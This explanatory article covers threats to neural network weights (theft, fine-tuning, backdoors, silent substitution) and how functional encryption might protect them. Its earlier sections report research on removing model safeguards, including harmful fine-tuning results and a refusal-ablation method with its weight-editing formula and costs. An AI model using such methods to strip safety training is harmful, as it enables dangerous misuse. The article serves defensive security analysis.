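# Functional encryption and trusted execution environments as protection for neural network weights against tampering

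## What tampering with model weights means and who could do it

Functional encryption and trusted execution environments are two ways of computing with data while keeping that data from the people who run the computer. Functional encryption lets the holder of a special key learn the result of one chosen computation on encrypted data, and nothing else about the data. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor, designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing the code and data inside it. Either technique could in principle let a company give its neural network to someone else to run while limiting what that person can learn about the model or do to it.

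The weights to be protected are the learned numbers that determine what a neural network computes. One layer of a network takes a list of numbers x and returns g(Wx + b), where the table W and the list b hold weights and g is a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A large language model stacks many layers and holds billions of weights. Training adjusts them step by step until the outputs are good. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that weights "capture what the model has learned".

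Model weights are also a compact target because they form a single digital artefact. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the American research organisation RAND, contrasts them with a laboratory's research know-how, which is scattered across code, documents and people's heads. A thief can steal the weights as a single artefact, but their owner can also encrypt them that way.

### What readable weights give their holder

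RAND (2024) compared the cost of training a model with the cost of running a stolen one. Training cost an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Besides the weights, a thief needs the architecture, which is how the model's layers fit together, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

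A company that keeps its weights on its own servers usually sells only black-box access, in which customers submit inputs and see outputs but never the weights. The company can filter requests and answers, log who asks for what, and close accounts. It can also update, restrict or withdraw the model, as Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test*. These controls are separate from the weights, so they don't apply to copies run elsewhere. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, and see no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. A copy does keep the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, but that tendency is stored in the weights, and anyone who can read the weights can change them in a copy.

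### Four things an adversary might do

Machine-learning researchers usually use "tampering" to mean only changes to the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines it as modifying a model's weights or its latent representations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while producing an answer. An owner who hands a model over to others faces other risks as well.

The most obvious worry is that someone will copy the weights, which the owner may never notice because the original stays untouched. RAND knew of at least one irreversible leak, and perhaps two, of models that ranked among the best at the time. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

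An adversary can also alter the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's weights and behaviour, can remove its refusals. It can also add a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input. Casper and colleagues consider open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, more exposed to such tampering because they often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, and a single participant is enough to introduce a hidden change.

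Silent substitution requires no training. The server operator loads a different model from the one the customer is paying for, perhaps a smaller, cheaper one or one with a backdoor. The swap is hard to detect because a customer with black-box access sees only the model's answers, and a language model's answers vary from one try to the next even when the model stays the same.

Finally, someone may run the genuine model without permission, whether outside the licence terms, for more queries than they bought, or after the owner has withdrawn it. Legal terms do little to prevent this. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence explicitly forbade it.

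### How easily safeguards come off

Fine-tuning is the form of tampering with the most experimental evidence. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3 models, in five sizes from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They used eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, data-centre chips that anyone can rent. They then tested the models with requests about biological weapons. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of these requests, while the fine-tuned models complied with up to 95%. The models' accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology barely changed, so the original safety training had hidden the knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning typically lowered the scores of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points.

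The same researchers tried a second method, refusal ablation, that needs no training and avoided most of this damage. The attacker runs harmful and harmless prompts through the network, averages the internal values for each group and takes the difference. This yields a direction r along which the network represents refusal. Every weight matrix W that writes into the network's running internal state then becomes

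W′ = W − (r rᵀ / ‖r‖²) W,

which deletes from the matrix's output whatever lies along r. The edited model can no longer produce the signal on which refusing depends.

In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic examined GLM-5.3, a far more capable, open-weight Chinese model that can build working cyberattacks on its own. They got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, and only ablation worked every time. According to Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, ablation took about 2,200 GPU-hours, or $4,400, and Anthropic estimates that a practised team would need about $1,200. Refusals of clearly harmful requests fell from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, with no loss on science questions. As Vonk notes, Anthropic keeps its own weights closed and competes with GLM-5.3's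 maker, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but FAR.AI's results on older models support it.

Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports results for seven chat models fine-tuned on harmless data. Training on Alpaca, a common set of instructions with answers, weakened refusals in all 21 runs that used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. The median rise in harmful compliance was 22 percentage points. Training on data for narrow tasks mostly did not weaken refusals.

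Attempts to train safeguards deeply enough to survive tampering have mostly failed so far. Hossain and colleagues tested nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, and searched through 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack. For every model, at least one attack raised the score for harmful answers above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 while lowering the score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) attributes the weakness to the fact that each of the fifteen defences it surveys assumes a limited attacker, such as one who trains only briefly, when someone who holds the weights can train for longer. One of the six defences that the researchers tested did keep harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. Still, Casper and colleagues expect such defences to make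 harmful fine-tuning laborious at best, so keeping the weights out of the attacker's reach is the more reliable plan.

### Secrecy, integrity and control of use

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) describes security as protecting the components of an AI system from unauthorised access, use or tampering. For weights, this involves three guarantees. Secrecy means nobody can read the weights without permission. Integrity means nobody can change or replace them unnoticed. Control of use means the owner decides who runs the model, on what terms and for how long.

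| Act | Guarantee that stops it | What the guarantee leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | Secrecy | Model extraction, the imitation of a model from its outputs |
| Fine-tuning away safeguards or adding a backdoor | Secrecy, against someone who wants an altered copy for their own use; integrity, against someone who passes an altered copy off as the original | Retraining through a fine-tuning service that the owner itself offers |
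| Silently serving a different model | Integrity, if the customer can check the model that is actually running | Misuse of the right model |
| Running the model without permission | Control of use | Harmful requests from customers who have permission |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count, shows that being able to verify a model's integrity doesn't prevent tampering. Anyone who downloads it can compute a cryptographic hash of the files, a short fingerprint that changes if a single bit changes, and compare it with the hash of the published version. If the two match, nobody has altered the copy, but the person who downloaded it can still retrain it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity,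 to find out how dangerous others could make it. The retrained files no longer match the published hash, but that doesn't matter to someone who wants the retrained model.

Users who host the open-weight model GLM-5.2 themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well or badly those safeguards resist clever prompts, according to NIST (2026). Copies of a published model still need protection against tampering. A hospital that runs one, for example, needs to know that nobody has planted a backdoor in its copy. RAND's conclusion that securing particular copies of a published model has no value is therefore right only about keeping the weights secret.

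Secrecy can likewise exist without the other two. An attacker who cannot read an encrypted weight file may still be able to replace it, and the machine will load the replacement unless something checks it. A company may also keep its weights secret while selling fine-tuning as a service. Hossain and colleagues describe attacks on such services that mix a small share of harmful examples into harmless training data to get past the provider's checks. The customer ends up with a model that has lost its safeguards, even though the weights never left the company.

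### Who the adversaries are

RAND's study covers theft and does not address integrity, but many of its 38 routes to the weights would work just as well for someone who wants to alter them. The study ranks attackers in five classes by their resources. Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes the range as running from opportunistic criminals to well-funded nation-state operations; Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the study. For encryption and TEEs, an attacker's position matters as much as its budget.

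An outside thief starts with no access and has to break in by tricking an employee out of a password, exploiting outdated software, or finding a poorly guarded spare copy of the weights. The tools can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its user full remote control of a device.

A customer that runs the model on its own machines doesn't need to break in, because the owner has delivered the weights, perhaps in encrypted form. The customer controls the operating system, can study the machine for as long as it likes, and can open the case. It therefore has the access of both an administrator and a technician, and ranks below them here only because most customers have less expertise and could lose their contract.

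A cloud administrator at the company that rents out the computers controls the host, meaning the machine, its operating system and its hypervisor (the software that creates and manages virtual machines). On an ordinary host, the administrator can therefore read a tenant's memory, copy the weights or load another model. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, and the study's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired.

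Someone with physical access, such as a data-centre technician, can bypass the software. They can attach equipment to the memory or use side channels, which leak information through timing, memory access patterns or power use. RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible side-channel attacks are.

A state can do all of this at once and spend years on it. RAND judged eight of the attack routes it listed probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for one or both of the two strongest. The list includes armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND also warns that its estimates are too optimistic for companies in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

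### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. Encryption at rest protects weights on a disk, and encryption in transit protects them as they cross a network. Both are routine, and both prevent someone who steals the disk or taps the cable from reading the weights without the key. Neither protects the weights during computation, because an ordinary program has to decrypt them into memory before the processor can multiply with them, and whoever controls the machine can read them there. Methods that keep data protected during computation are generally called encryption in use.

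Homomorphic encryption lets a machine compute directly on encrypted data, but the result is also encrypted, so someone with the decryption key has to decrypt every result. In secure multi-party computation, several parties each hold part of the data and compute jointly by exchanging messages. No party learns the others' parts, provided that not too many of them collude. Functional encryption lets whoever holds the key for a particular computation read its result but learn nothing else about the data. A trusted execution environment (TEE) computes on readable data and relies on the hardware to keep everyone else from accessing it.

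These differences matter most when the customer needs to run the model independently. Under homomorphic encryption, the owner, or someone the owner trusts with the key, has to decrypt each answer. Multi-party computation needs the other parties to take part in every run. Both methods give the owner some control over use, since the owner can refuse, but they also require the owner to stay involved. Functional encryption and TEEs can both give the customer a readable answer without involving the owner in each query. The security of functional encryption depends on mathematical assumptions, while that of a TEE depends on a manufacturer's hardware.

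## How functional encryption works

In functional encryption, an authority issues keys and decides which result each key reveals. Boneh, Sahai and Waters first formalized the idea in *Functional Encryption* (2011). In one of their examples, a cloud service stores encrypted photographs, and the police could receive a key that decrypts every picture containing a particular face and reveals nothing about the rest. The owner of a neural network could likewise encrypt the weights and hand out keys that reveal only the network's outputs on particular inputs.

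### The four algorithms

A functional encryption scheme supports some family of functions and consists of four algorithms:

- Setup(λ) produces a master public key mpk, which anyone may have, and a master secret key msk, which the authority keeps. The security parameter λ determines how long the keys are and how hard the scheme is to break.
- KeyGen(msk, f) produces a function key sk_f for one function f in the family.
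- Encrypt(mpk, m) turns a message m into a ciphertext c.
- Decrypt(sk_f, c) returns f(m).

The scheme is correct if Decrypt(KeyGen(msk, f), Encrypt(mpk, m)) = f(m) for every supported function and every message. Ordinary public-key encryption is the special case with a single function, f(m) = m. In attribute-based encryption, another special case, f returns the whole message to users who satisfy a policy and nothing to anyone else. Boneh and colleagues also define an "empty key" to represent the information that a ciphertext reveals to everyone. This is usually the length of the message, so an encrypted model would still reveal roughly how many weights it has.

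If the list of functions is short, ordinary encryption is enough. The sender computes f₁(m), f₂(m) and so on, encrypts each result under a different public key, and sends all the ciphertexts. The key for f₃ is the third decryption key. Boneh and colleagues call this the brute-force construction and prove it secure, but its ciphertexts grow with the number of functions. A neuron that reads a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible inputs, which is too many answers to encrypt in advance. The hard part is supporting a family of functions too large to list while keeping the ciphertexts and keys short.

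### Indistinguishability and collusion

It is surprisingly hard to define what it means for a key to reveal f(m) "and nothing else". Boneh and colleagues begin with a game. The adversary receives mpk, asks for function keys of its choice, and submits two messages, m₀ and m₁. A referee encrypts one of them at random. The adversary can then ask for more keys before guessing which message the ciphertext contains. The scheme has indistinguishability security if, for every efficient adversary,

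Pr[adversary answers "1" when c encrypts m₀] − Pr[adversary answers "1" when c encrypts m₁] = negl(λ),

where negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero faster than 1/λ, 1/λ² or any other fixed power. The adversary has to obey one rule. Every key it obtains must satisfy f(m₀) = f(m₁), since otherwise it could decrypt the challenge and compare.

Suppose the message is a list of three weights and a customer holds a key that reveals the sum of the first and third. The customer can tell (2, −1, 3) from (0, 0, 1) because the sums are 5 and 1. The customer should not be able to tell (2, −1, 3) from (4, 0, 1), since both sums are 5.

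The game sets no limit on the number of keys, so a scheme that is secure under it is also collusion resistant. People who pool their keys for f₁, f₂ and f₃ learn f₁(m), f₂(m) and f₃(m), but nothing more about m. Weaker schemes are secure only if the adversary holds at most q keys, where q is fixed at setup. This limit matters when encrypting weights, because one customer with a thousand keys poses the same risk as a thousand colluding customers with one key each.

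Boneh and colleagues also show that some useless schemes pass the game. Let π be a one-way permutation, a scrambling of messages that anyone can compute but nobody can feasibly undo, and suppose the only function key is meant to reveal π(m). One such scheme encrypts m itself in the ordinary way, so the key holder reads m instead of π(m). The adversary may submit only pairs with π(m₀) = π(m₁), which forces m₀ = m₁. Since the two messages are identical, the adversary has nothing to distinguish, and the scheme counts as secure.

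The same gap matters for weights. Once a customer has enough outputs to determine the weights uniquely, indistinguishability security no longer guarantees that the weights stay secret, even if computing them from those outputs is infeasible.

### Simulation security and its limits

Simulation security closes this gap. It requires an efficient algorithm, the simulator, that never sees m and receives only the results the adversary is entitled to. From these it must produce a fake public key, ciphertext and function keys that no efficient observer can tell from real ones:

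(mpk, Encrypt(mpk, m), sk_f₁, …, sk_f_q) ≈ Simulator(f₁, f₁(m), …, f_q, f_q(m), length of m).

If the fakes are that convincing, the real ciphertext and keys can't contain anything useful beyond the results. The bad scheme above fails because a simulator given only π(m) would have to invert π to produce m.

This stronger guarantee is often unattainable. Boneh and colleagues proved that it is unattainable for identity-based encryption, in which a key for a name decrypts the messages addressed to that name. Suppose keys are L bits long. The adversary requests encryptions of L + λ random bits, all addressed to one name, and then the key for that name. The simulator must produce the ciphertexts before it receives the bits, and then find a key that decrypts them correctly. There are only 2^L possible keys but 2^(L+λ) possible bit strings, so for almost every string no suitable key exists.

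In 2013, Agrawal, Gorbunov, Vaikuntanathan and Wee proved a second limit, which concerns many keys instead of many messages. In their proof, the message is the seed of a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without the seed, and each function key reveals the output at one point. The adversary collects q keys before seeing the ciphertext. The simulator has to produce those keys before it receives the q outputs, so the outputs have to fit into the ciphertext. Random-looking data cannot be compressed, so the ciphertext must grow at least in proportion to q. A scheme for general functions therefore cannot have fixed-length ciphertexts and be simulation-secure against an unlimited number of keys obtained before the ciphertext.

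In *On the Feasibility of Simulation-Secure Quantum Functional Encryption*, Barhoush, Mehta and colleagues (2026) showed that both barriers largely remain when the scheme itself may use quantum computers and quantum ciphertexts. They avoided the barriers by assuming that the adversary has too little memory to store the ciphertexts or the keys, but that assumption hardly fits a customer who keeps the encrypted weights on disk. Cryptographers can also assume a random oracle, an idealised hash function that everyone can query. Boneh and colleagues used one to achieve simulation security for attribute-based encryption, but Agrawal, Koppula and Waters proved that simulation security for pseudorandom functions is impossible even with random oracles.

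Both proofs depend on the order of events. They don't apply if the owner encrypts one model and only then starts issuing keys, because the simulator can tailor each key to its result when issuing it. Barhoush and colleagues cite a scheme for general functions that is simulation-secure in almost exactly this setting, with one ciphertext, at most one key issued before encryption and any number afterwards. However, the scheme relies on program obfuscation, which requires an extremely large amount of computation.

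### A scheme for one neuron

Practical schemes support far simpler functions. *Simple Functional Encryption Schemes for Inner Products* (Abdalla, Bourse and colleagues, 2015) presents one for the inner product w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_nx_n, the weighted sum that a neuron computes before adding its bias and applying its activation function. To protect the weights, the owner encrypts w, and each function key is specific to one input x.

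The scheme uses a group of prime order p with a generator g. The group's p elements are the powers g⁰, g¹, …, g^(p−1), and exponents wrap around at p. Computing g^a from a is quick, but recovering a from g^a, called finding a discrete logarithm, is infeasible when p is hundreds of bits long and a could be any number below p.

Setup picks random secret numbers s₁, …, s_n, which together form the master secret key s. It publishes h_i = g^(s_i) for each of them.

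Encrypt picks one random number r and outputs c₀ = g^r and, for each weight w_i, c_i = h_i^r · g^(w_i). The factor h_i^r masks the weight. Each pair (c₀, c_i) is a ciphertext in ElGamal, a public-key encryption scheme from the 1980s, and all n pairs share the same r.

KeyGen computes the function key for x as sk_x = s·x = s₁x₁ + … + s_nx_n, reduced modulo p. The key is a single number however long the input is.

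Decrypt raises each c_i to the power x_i, multiplies the results and divides by c₀^(sk_x). Since c_i = g^(r·s_i + w_i), the product equals g^(r(s·x) + w·x). The divisor is g^(r(s·x)), so the masks cancel and g^(w·x) remains. The key holder finds w·x by searching for the exponent.

In a small example, the weights are w = (2, −1, 3). The group consists of the p = 11 distinct powers of g = 2 modulo 23. The secrets are s = (3, 5, 7), and the random number is r = 4.

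| Step | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | h_i = g^(s_i) | 8, 9, 13 |
| Ciphertext, first part | c₀ = g^r | 16 |
| Ciphertext, masked weights | c_i = h_i^r · g^(w_i) | 8, 3, 6 |
| Function key for x = (1, 0, 1) | s₁ + s₃ | 10 |
| Decryption | c₁ · c₃ / c₀¹⁰ | 9, which is 2⁵ |

The key holder obtains 9, then tries the powers of 2 in turn and stops at 2⁵ = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The answer is the exponent, 5, which is the sum of the first and third weights.

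In a group of realistic size, the search succeeds only if w·x is known to lie in a fairly small range. The owner therefore has to round the weights to whole numbers. With 784 weights between −128 and 127 and pixel values between 0 and 255, the sum lies within about 25.6 million of zero. The search is then easy, because a standard shortcut finds the exponent in about the square root of the range, here roughly 7,200 steps. Greater precision widens the range and lengthens the search.

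Decryption uses x itself as well as sk_x, so the key holder has to know x. This is harmless when x is the customer's own input. If the owner instead put the weights in the key and encrypted the inputs, the customer could read the weights. That arrangement therefore needs function hiding, which means that a function key does not reveal which function it computes. Without function hiding, the weights have to go into the ciphertext, and the customer has to get keys for its inputs from the owner.

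Security rests on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which holds that nobody can efficiently tell g^(ab) from a random group element, given g^a and g^b. In the security game, the adversary must tell which of two weight vectors, w₀ or w₁, a ciphertext encrypts. It may obtain keys only for inputs x with w₀·x = w₁·x, which are the inputs orthogonal to w₁ − w₀. The proof places the unknown exponent a along w₁ − w₀, so it can still compute every permitted key. It then builds the challenge ciphertext from g^b and an element that is either g^(ab) or random. If the element is g^(ab), the ciphertext correctly encrypts w₀ or w₁. If it is random, the ciphertext encrypts a random mixture u·w₀ + (1 − u)·w₁, on which every permitted key gives the same result as on w₀ and w₁. The ciphertext then reveals nothing about which vector was chosen. An adversary that wins the game could therefore be used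 to tell g^(ab) from random, contrary to the assumption.

This proof covers only selective security, in which the adversary has to name w₀ and w₁ before it sees the public key. Agrawal, Libert and Stehlé removed this restriction in *Fully Secure Functional Encryption for Inner Products, from Standard Assumptions*. A large quantum computer could break the scheme by computing discrete logarithms. Abdalla and colleagues also built a version on learning with errors, a problem about solving linear equations with small errors added, which most cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. This version also avoids the search for a discrete logarithm. Roy and Dutta (2025) set out to implement a lattice-based inner-product scheme of this general kind.

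### How many keys expose the weights

A customer who holds keys for three inputs to the toy neuron learns three sums:

| Input x | Function key s·x mod 11 | Revealed w·x |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1) | 10 | w₁ + w₃ = 5 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | w₂ + w₃ = 2 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 8 | w₁ + w₂ = 1 |

Adding the three equations gives 2(w₁ + w₂ + w₃) = 8, so the weights sum to 4. The customer then subtracts each equation from that total and recovers all three weights, w₂ = −1, w₁ = 2 and w₃ = 3, without breaking any encryption.

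Abdalla and colleagues stress that no scheme could prevent this. If the inputs form a basis, meaning that every other input is a linear combination of them, their inner products with w determine w completely, so anyone allowed to learn those inner products can compute the weights. Collusion resistance doesn't help, because it only stops key holders from learning more than their combined results imply, and these results are enough to recover the weights.

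The keys themselves also add up. Since s·x + s·x′ = s·(x + x′), two keys sk_x and sk_x′ yield a valid key

a·sk_x + b·sk_x′ = s·(ax + bx′)

for any whole numbers a and b. In the toy example, subtracting the key for (0, 1, 1) from the key for (1, 0, 1) gives 10 − 1 = 9, which is the correct key for (1, −1, 0) and reveals w₁ − w₂ = 3. The owner never issued it. For a single encrypted neuron this adds nothing, since the customer could have subtracted the two answers instead. It does undermine any attempt to control use by counting keys, because the holder of two keys can make as many more as it likes, and those keys work on everything encrypted under the same public key.

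With enough keys, the customer can also recover the master secret key. Adding the keys for (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) and subtracting the key for (0, 1, 1) gives a key for (2, 0, 0), and halving it modulo 11 gives s₁ = 3. The other two secrets follow in the same way. If the owner has encrypted a whole layer under one public key, one neuron at a time, the same three keys are enough to decrypt every neuron in the layer and any the owner adds later.

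A neuron that reads a 28-by-28 image has 784 weights, so 784 keys for linearly independent inputs reveal all of them. If the owner also encrypts the bias, as an extra weight whose input is always 1, the number rises to 785. Ordinary photographs might require somewhat more keys, since a pixel that is black in every picture reveals nothing about its weight, but a customer who can choose the inputs needs no more than one key per weight. The owner could refuse to issue the 784th key and leave the customer with one unknown. The customer could still compute the neuron's exact output on every linear combination of the 783 inputs it had keys for, and it might guess the remaining unknown from what it knows about typical weights.

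### Quadratic functions

Quadratic schemes support sums of products of two encrypted values, such as 3m₁m₂ − m₂². They can handle a neuron whose activation function squares the weighted sum, because (w·x)² is a sum of the products w_iw_j, each multiplied by the known number x_ix_j.

An inner-product scheme can also compute quadratic functions if the owner encrypts every product w_iw_j separately. For 784 weights, that means 614,656 products, or about half as many without duplicates. Quadratic schemes avoid encrypting each product by using a pairing, an operation e that multiplies two hidden exponents without revealing either. It takes g₁^a from one group and g₂^b from another and returns g_T^(ab) in a third.

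The ciphertext must also mask its values, and Wee, in *Functional Encryption for Quadratic Functions from k-Lin, Revisited*, gives a neat method of removing the masks after the multiplication. In simplified form, the owner masks two values z₁ and z₂ with secret numbers a and b and publishes y₁ = z₁ + a and y₂ = z₂ + b in the exponents. Multiplying out and rearranging gives

z₁z₂ = y₁y₂ − (a·z₂ + y₁·b).

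The decryptor obtains y₁y₂ from the pairing. The unwanted terms in brackets are linear in a·z₂ and y₁·b, which the owner knows when encrypting. The owner encrypts these quantities under an inner-product scheme, and the function key reveals only their total for the chosen quadratic function. The full scheme structures the masks so that the list of these extra quantities grows in proportion to the number of values, not to its square. Wee's most efficient version needs about 3,900 group elements to encrypt 784 values, and each function key is two group elements plus a public description of the function.

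Wee proves simulation security against any number of colluding key holders when the adversary chooses the message before requesting keys. This setting fits an owner who encrypts a model first and issues keys later. The proof needs a somewhat stronger assumption than the inner-product scheme does, and decryption still produces the answer as an exponent, so the decryptor again has to search for it.

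Squaring slows the extraction of the weights but does not prevent it. The three keys from the toy example would now reveal 25, 4 and 1, and the customer would not know whether each sum was positive or negative. A few more keys would show which sums have the same sign, although w and −w always give identical answers. A model with n weights has n(n + 1)/2 different products of two weights, counting squares, so 307,720 suitable keys are enough to solve for every product of 784 weights with linear algebra. Cleverer methods need far fewer.

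Quadratic schemes run on ordinary computers. *Reading in the Dark* (Dufour-Sans, Gay and Pointcheval, 2018) describes a prototype that encrypted images of handwritten digits instead of the weights, and encryption and decryption took a few seconds. Later work has mostly extended the technique to data from several sources. *Simulation Secure Multi-Input Quadratic Functional Encryption* (Alborch Escobar, Canard and Laguillaumie, 2024) presents the first secret-key scheme that evaluates quadratic functions across several ciphertexts with simulation security. *A New Construction Method for More Efficient Quadratic One-Time Noisy Multi-Client Functional* (Zalonis, Scheu-Hachtel and Armknecht, 2026) presents a scheme without pairings that trained a simple statistical model on private data 4.8 to 6.8 times as fast as comparable schemes. The tradeoff is that its answers contain noise and each client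 can encrypt only once per label, a tag such as a date.

### Arbitrary circuits

A deep network needs to multiply hidden values many times. If every layer squares its weighted sums, the output is a polynomial of degree 2 in the weights after one layer, 6 after two and 14 after three. Many common activation functions are not polynomials. A pairing can multiply hidden exponents only once, because its result lies in a third group where no further pairing is available. In 2011, Boneh and colleagues attributed their field's failure to get beyond inner products to this limit of pairings, which are also called bilinear maps. They called a scheme for every efficiently computable function the grand challenge.

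Homomorphic encryption can compute arbitrary functions on encrypted data, but the same key decrypts both the results and the original data, so a customer who can decrypt a result can also decrypt the weights. For every function the owner permits, a functional encryption scheme has to supply a key that reveals only that function's result. The scheme has to stay secure even though the customer holds all the ciphertexts and can experiment with them for as long as they like.

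Functional encryption can be built from ordinary public-key encryption if the owner caps the number of keys in advance at some number q. Such schemes treat decryption as a computation among several virtual parties and split the secrets so that q keys never expose enough of them to break the encryption. They become less efficient as q grows. Removing the cap has required much more demanding tools. One approach is to write a program that contains the decryption key, decrypts the message m, computes f(m) and outputs only the answer. Program obfuscation then hides the program's inner workings, and the obfuscated program serves as the function key. Abdalla and colleagues turned to inner products because they judged the first schemes of this kind far from practical.

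Obfuscation can now be built from well-founded assumptions, as Cini, Lai and Woo (2025) point out in *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE*. However, a quantum computer could break those constructions. The lattice-based alternatives meant to resist quantum attacks all rely on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which cryptanalysts have since broken, according to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*. An owner can't recall encrypted weights after releasing them, so the weights would be exposed even if an assumption failed ten years later.

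Running time is an even bigger problem. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) present *Diamond iO*, a lattice-based design that turns functional encryption into obfuscation. They estimate that the conversion step takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the time needed to run the obfuscated program. Decryption in the underlying functional encryption scheme takes up nearly all the rest, and they still describe obfuscation as far from practical.

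Measurements are rare. *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, Zero Knowledge's notes to a podcast interview with Suegami's team, Machina iO, reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte program. The team's roadmap, PSE's *Machina iO*, lists obfuscation at 64 bits or more among its goals for 2026, while a single 28-by-28 greyscale image takes up 6,272 bits.

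## What functional encryption can guarantee for a neural network

A neural network computes an output F(w, x) from its weights w and a customer's input x. Functional encryption uses a ciphertext and a function key, and the owner has to choose which of them will contain the weights. The owner can either encrypt the weights and use a separate function key for each input, or put the weights in a function key and have the inputs encrypted.

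### Encrypting the weights

The standard security definitions protect whatever is in the ciphertext, so the natural choice is to encrypt the weights w. The owner does this once, and the key for an input x computes f_x(w) = F(w, x). However, only the holder of the master secret key can make that key, so the owner has to take part in every query and learns every input.

At that point the owner has little reason to hand over the encrypted model. In the inner-product scheme for a single neuron, making the key for a 784-pixel image takes 784 multiplications of very large numbers. Computing the neuron's answer directly takes the same number of multiplications, but of small numbers, so the owner would do less work by answering the query itself. The one advantage of issuing keys is that the machine doing it needs only the master secret key, not the weights. But a thief who steals that key can decrypt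 every copy of the model the owner has given out.

The arrangement gives the owner about as much control over use as black-box access does, but it does not protect the weights' integrity. In the inner-product scheme, a customer who multiplies the ciphertext entry c_i by g^d adds d to the weight w_i without learning the weight, and the owner's function keys still work on the altered ciphertext. A customer who knew the refusal direction r could even apply refusal ablation to an encrypted table, after scaling the fractions to whole numbers, because the edit replaces each weight with a fixed combination of the weights in the same column. A signature on the original ciphertext would not prevent this, because a customer who wants an altered copy can ignore the signature, just as they can ignore the published hash of an open-weight model.

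With multi-input functional encryption, the owner does not need to issue a key for every query. The weights w and the input x are encrypted separately, and a single key for F works on the pair. In a secret-key scheme, however, the owner still has to encrypt every input. If the scheme lets customers encrypt their own inputs, a customer has everything needed to run the network on any input, just like a customer whose function key contains the weights.

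### Putting the weights in the key

A key for f_w(x) = F(w, x) works on any number of inputs, but an ordinary function key doesn't hide its function. *Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption* (Ryffel, Dufour-Sans and colleagues, 2019) uses a quadratic scheme in which each key consists of one group element and the function's coefficients in readable form. Decryption needs the coefficients as exponents. Anyone who receives the key can therefore copy the network. Ryffel and colleagues suggest function hiding as a useful extension when the network itself is sensitive.

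In a public-key scheme, function hiding turns out to be an extremely demanding requirement:

1. The owner runs Setup, publishes the master public key mpk, and gives the customer a function key sk for f_w.
2. The customer chooses an input x and computes c = Encrypt(mpk, x). Anyone can do this because mpk is public.
3. The customer runs Decrypt(sk, c) and obtains F(w, x).
4. The customer packages mpk, sk and the two algorithms as a single program P. Given any x, P returns F(w, x), as often as the customer likes and without contacting anyone.
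5. If sk reveals nothing about w beyond the network's outputs, neither does P, because everything else in it is public. P still runs, but its inner workings stay hidden, so it is an obfuscated version of the network.

This argument does not depend on keeping the input secret, since the customer chose x and already knows it. The owner therefore wants a public-key scheme to act as a program obfuscator. Conversely, an obfuscator would be enough to build such keys, as explained in the previous section.

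For simple functions, function hiding in a public-key scheme gives no protection. If the key computes w·x, the customer can encrypt (1, 0, …, 0) to learn w₁, then (0, 1, 0, …, 0) to learn w₂. After 784 encryptions, the customer has all 784 of the neuron's weights, just as 784 function keys would reveal the weights of an encrypted neuron.

Secret-key schemes avoid the problem by requiring the master secret key for encryption, so the customer can't carry out step 2. *Function-Hiding Inner Product Encryption Is Practical* (Kim, Lewi and colleagues, 2018) showed that function hiding is then possible with ordinary pairings, at least for inner products. However, the owner has to encrypt every input. This doesn't suit a customer that wants to run the network independently, but it could suit an owner that already has the inputs and only wants to rent a server. The cloud administrator would then see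 the results but not the inputs or the weights.

| Where the weights are | What each new input requires | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| In the ciphertext | A function key from the owner | The owner sees every input and could answer the query with less work |
| In a function key, secret-key scheme | Encryption by the owner | The owner sees every input |
| In a function key, public-key scheme | Nothing from the owner | Function hiding amounts to program obfuscation |
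| In one ciphertext of a multi-input scheme that lets customers encrypt their inputs | Nothing from the owner | Hiding the weights again amounts to program obfuscation |

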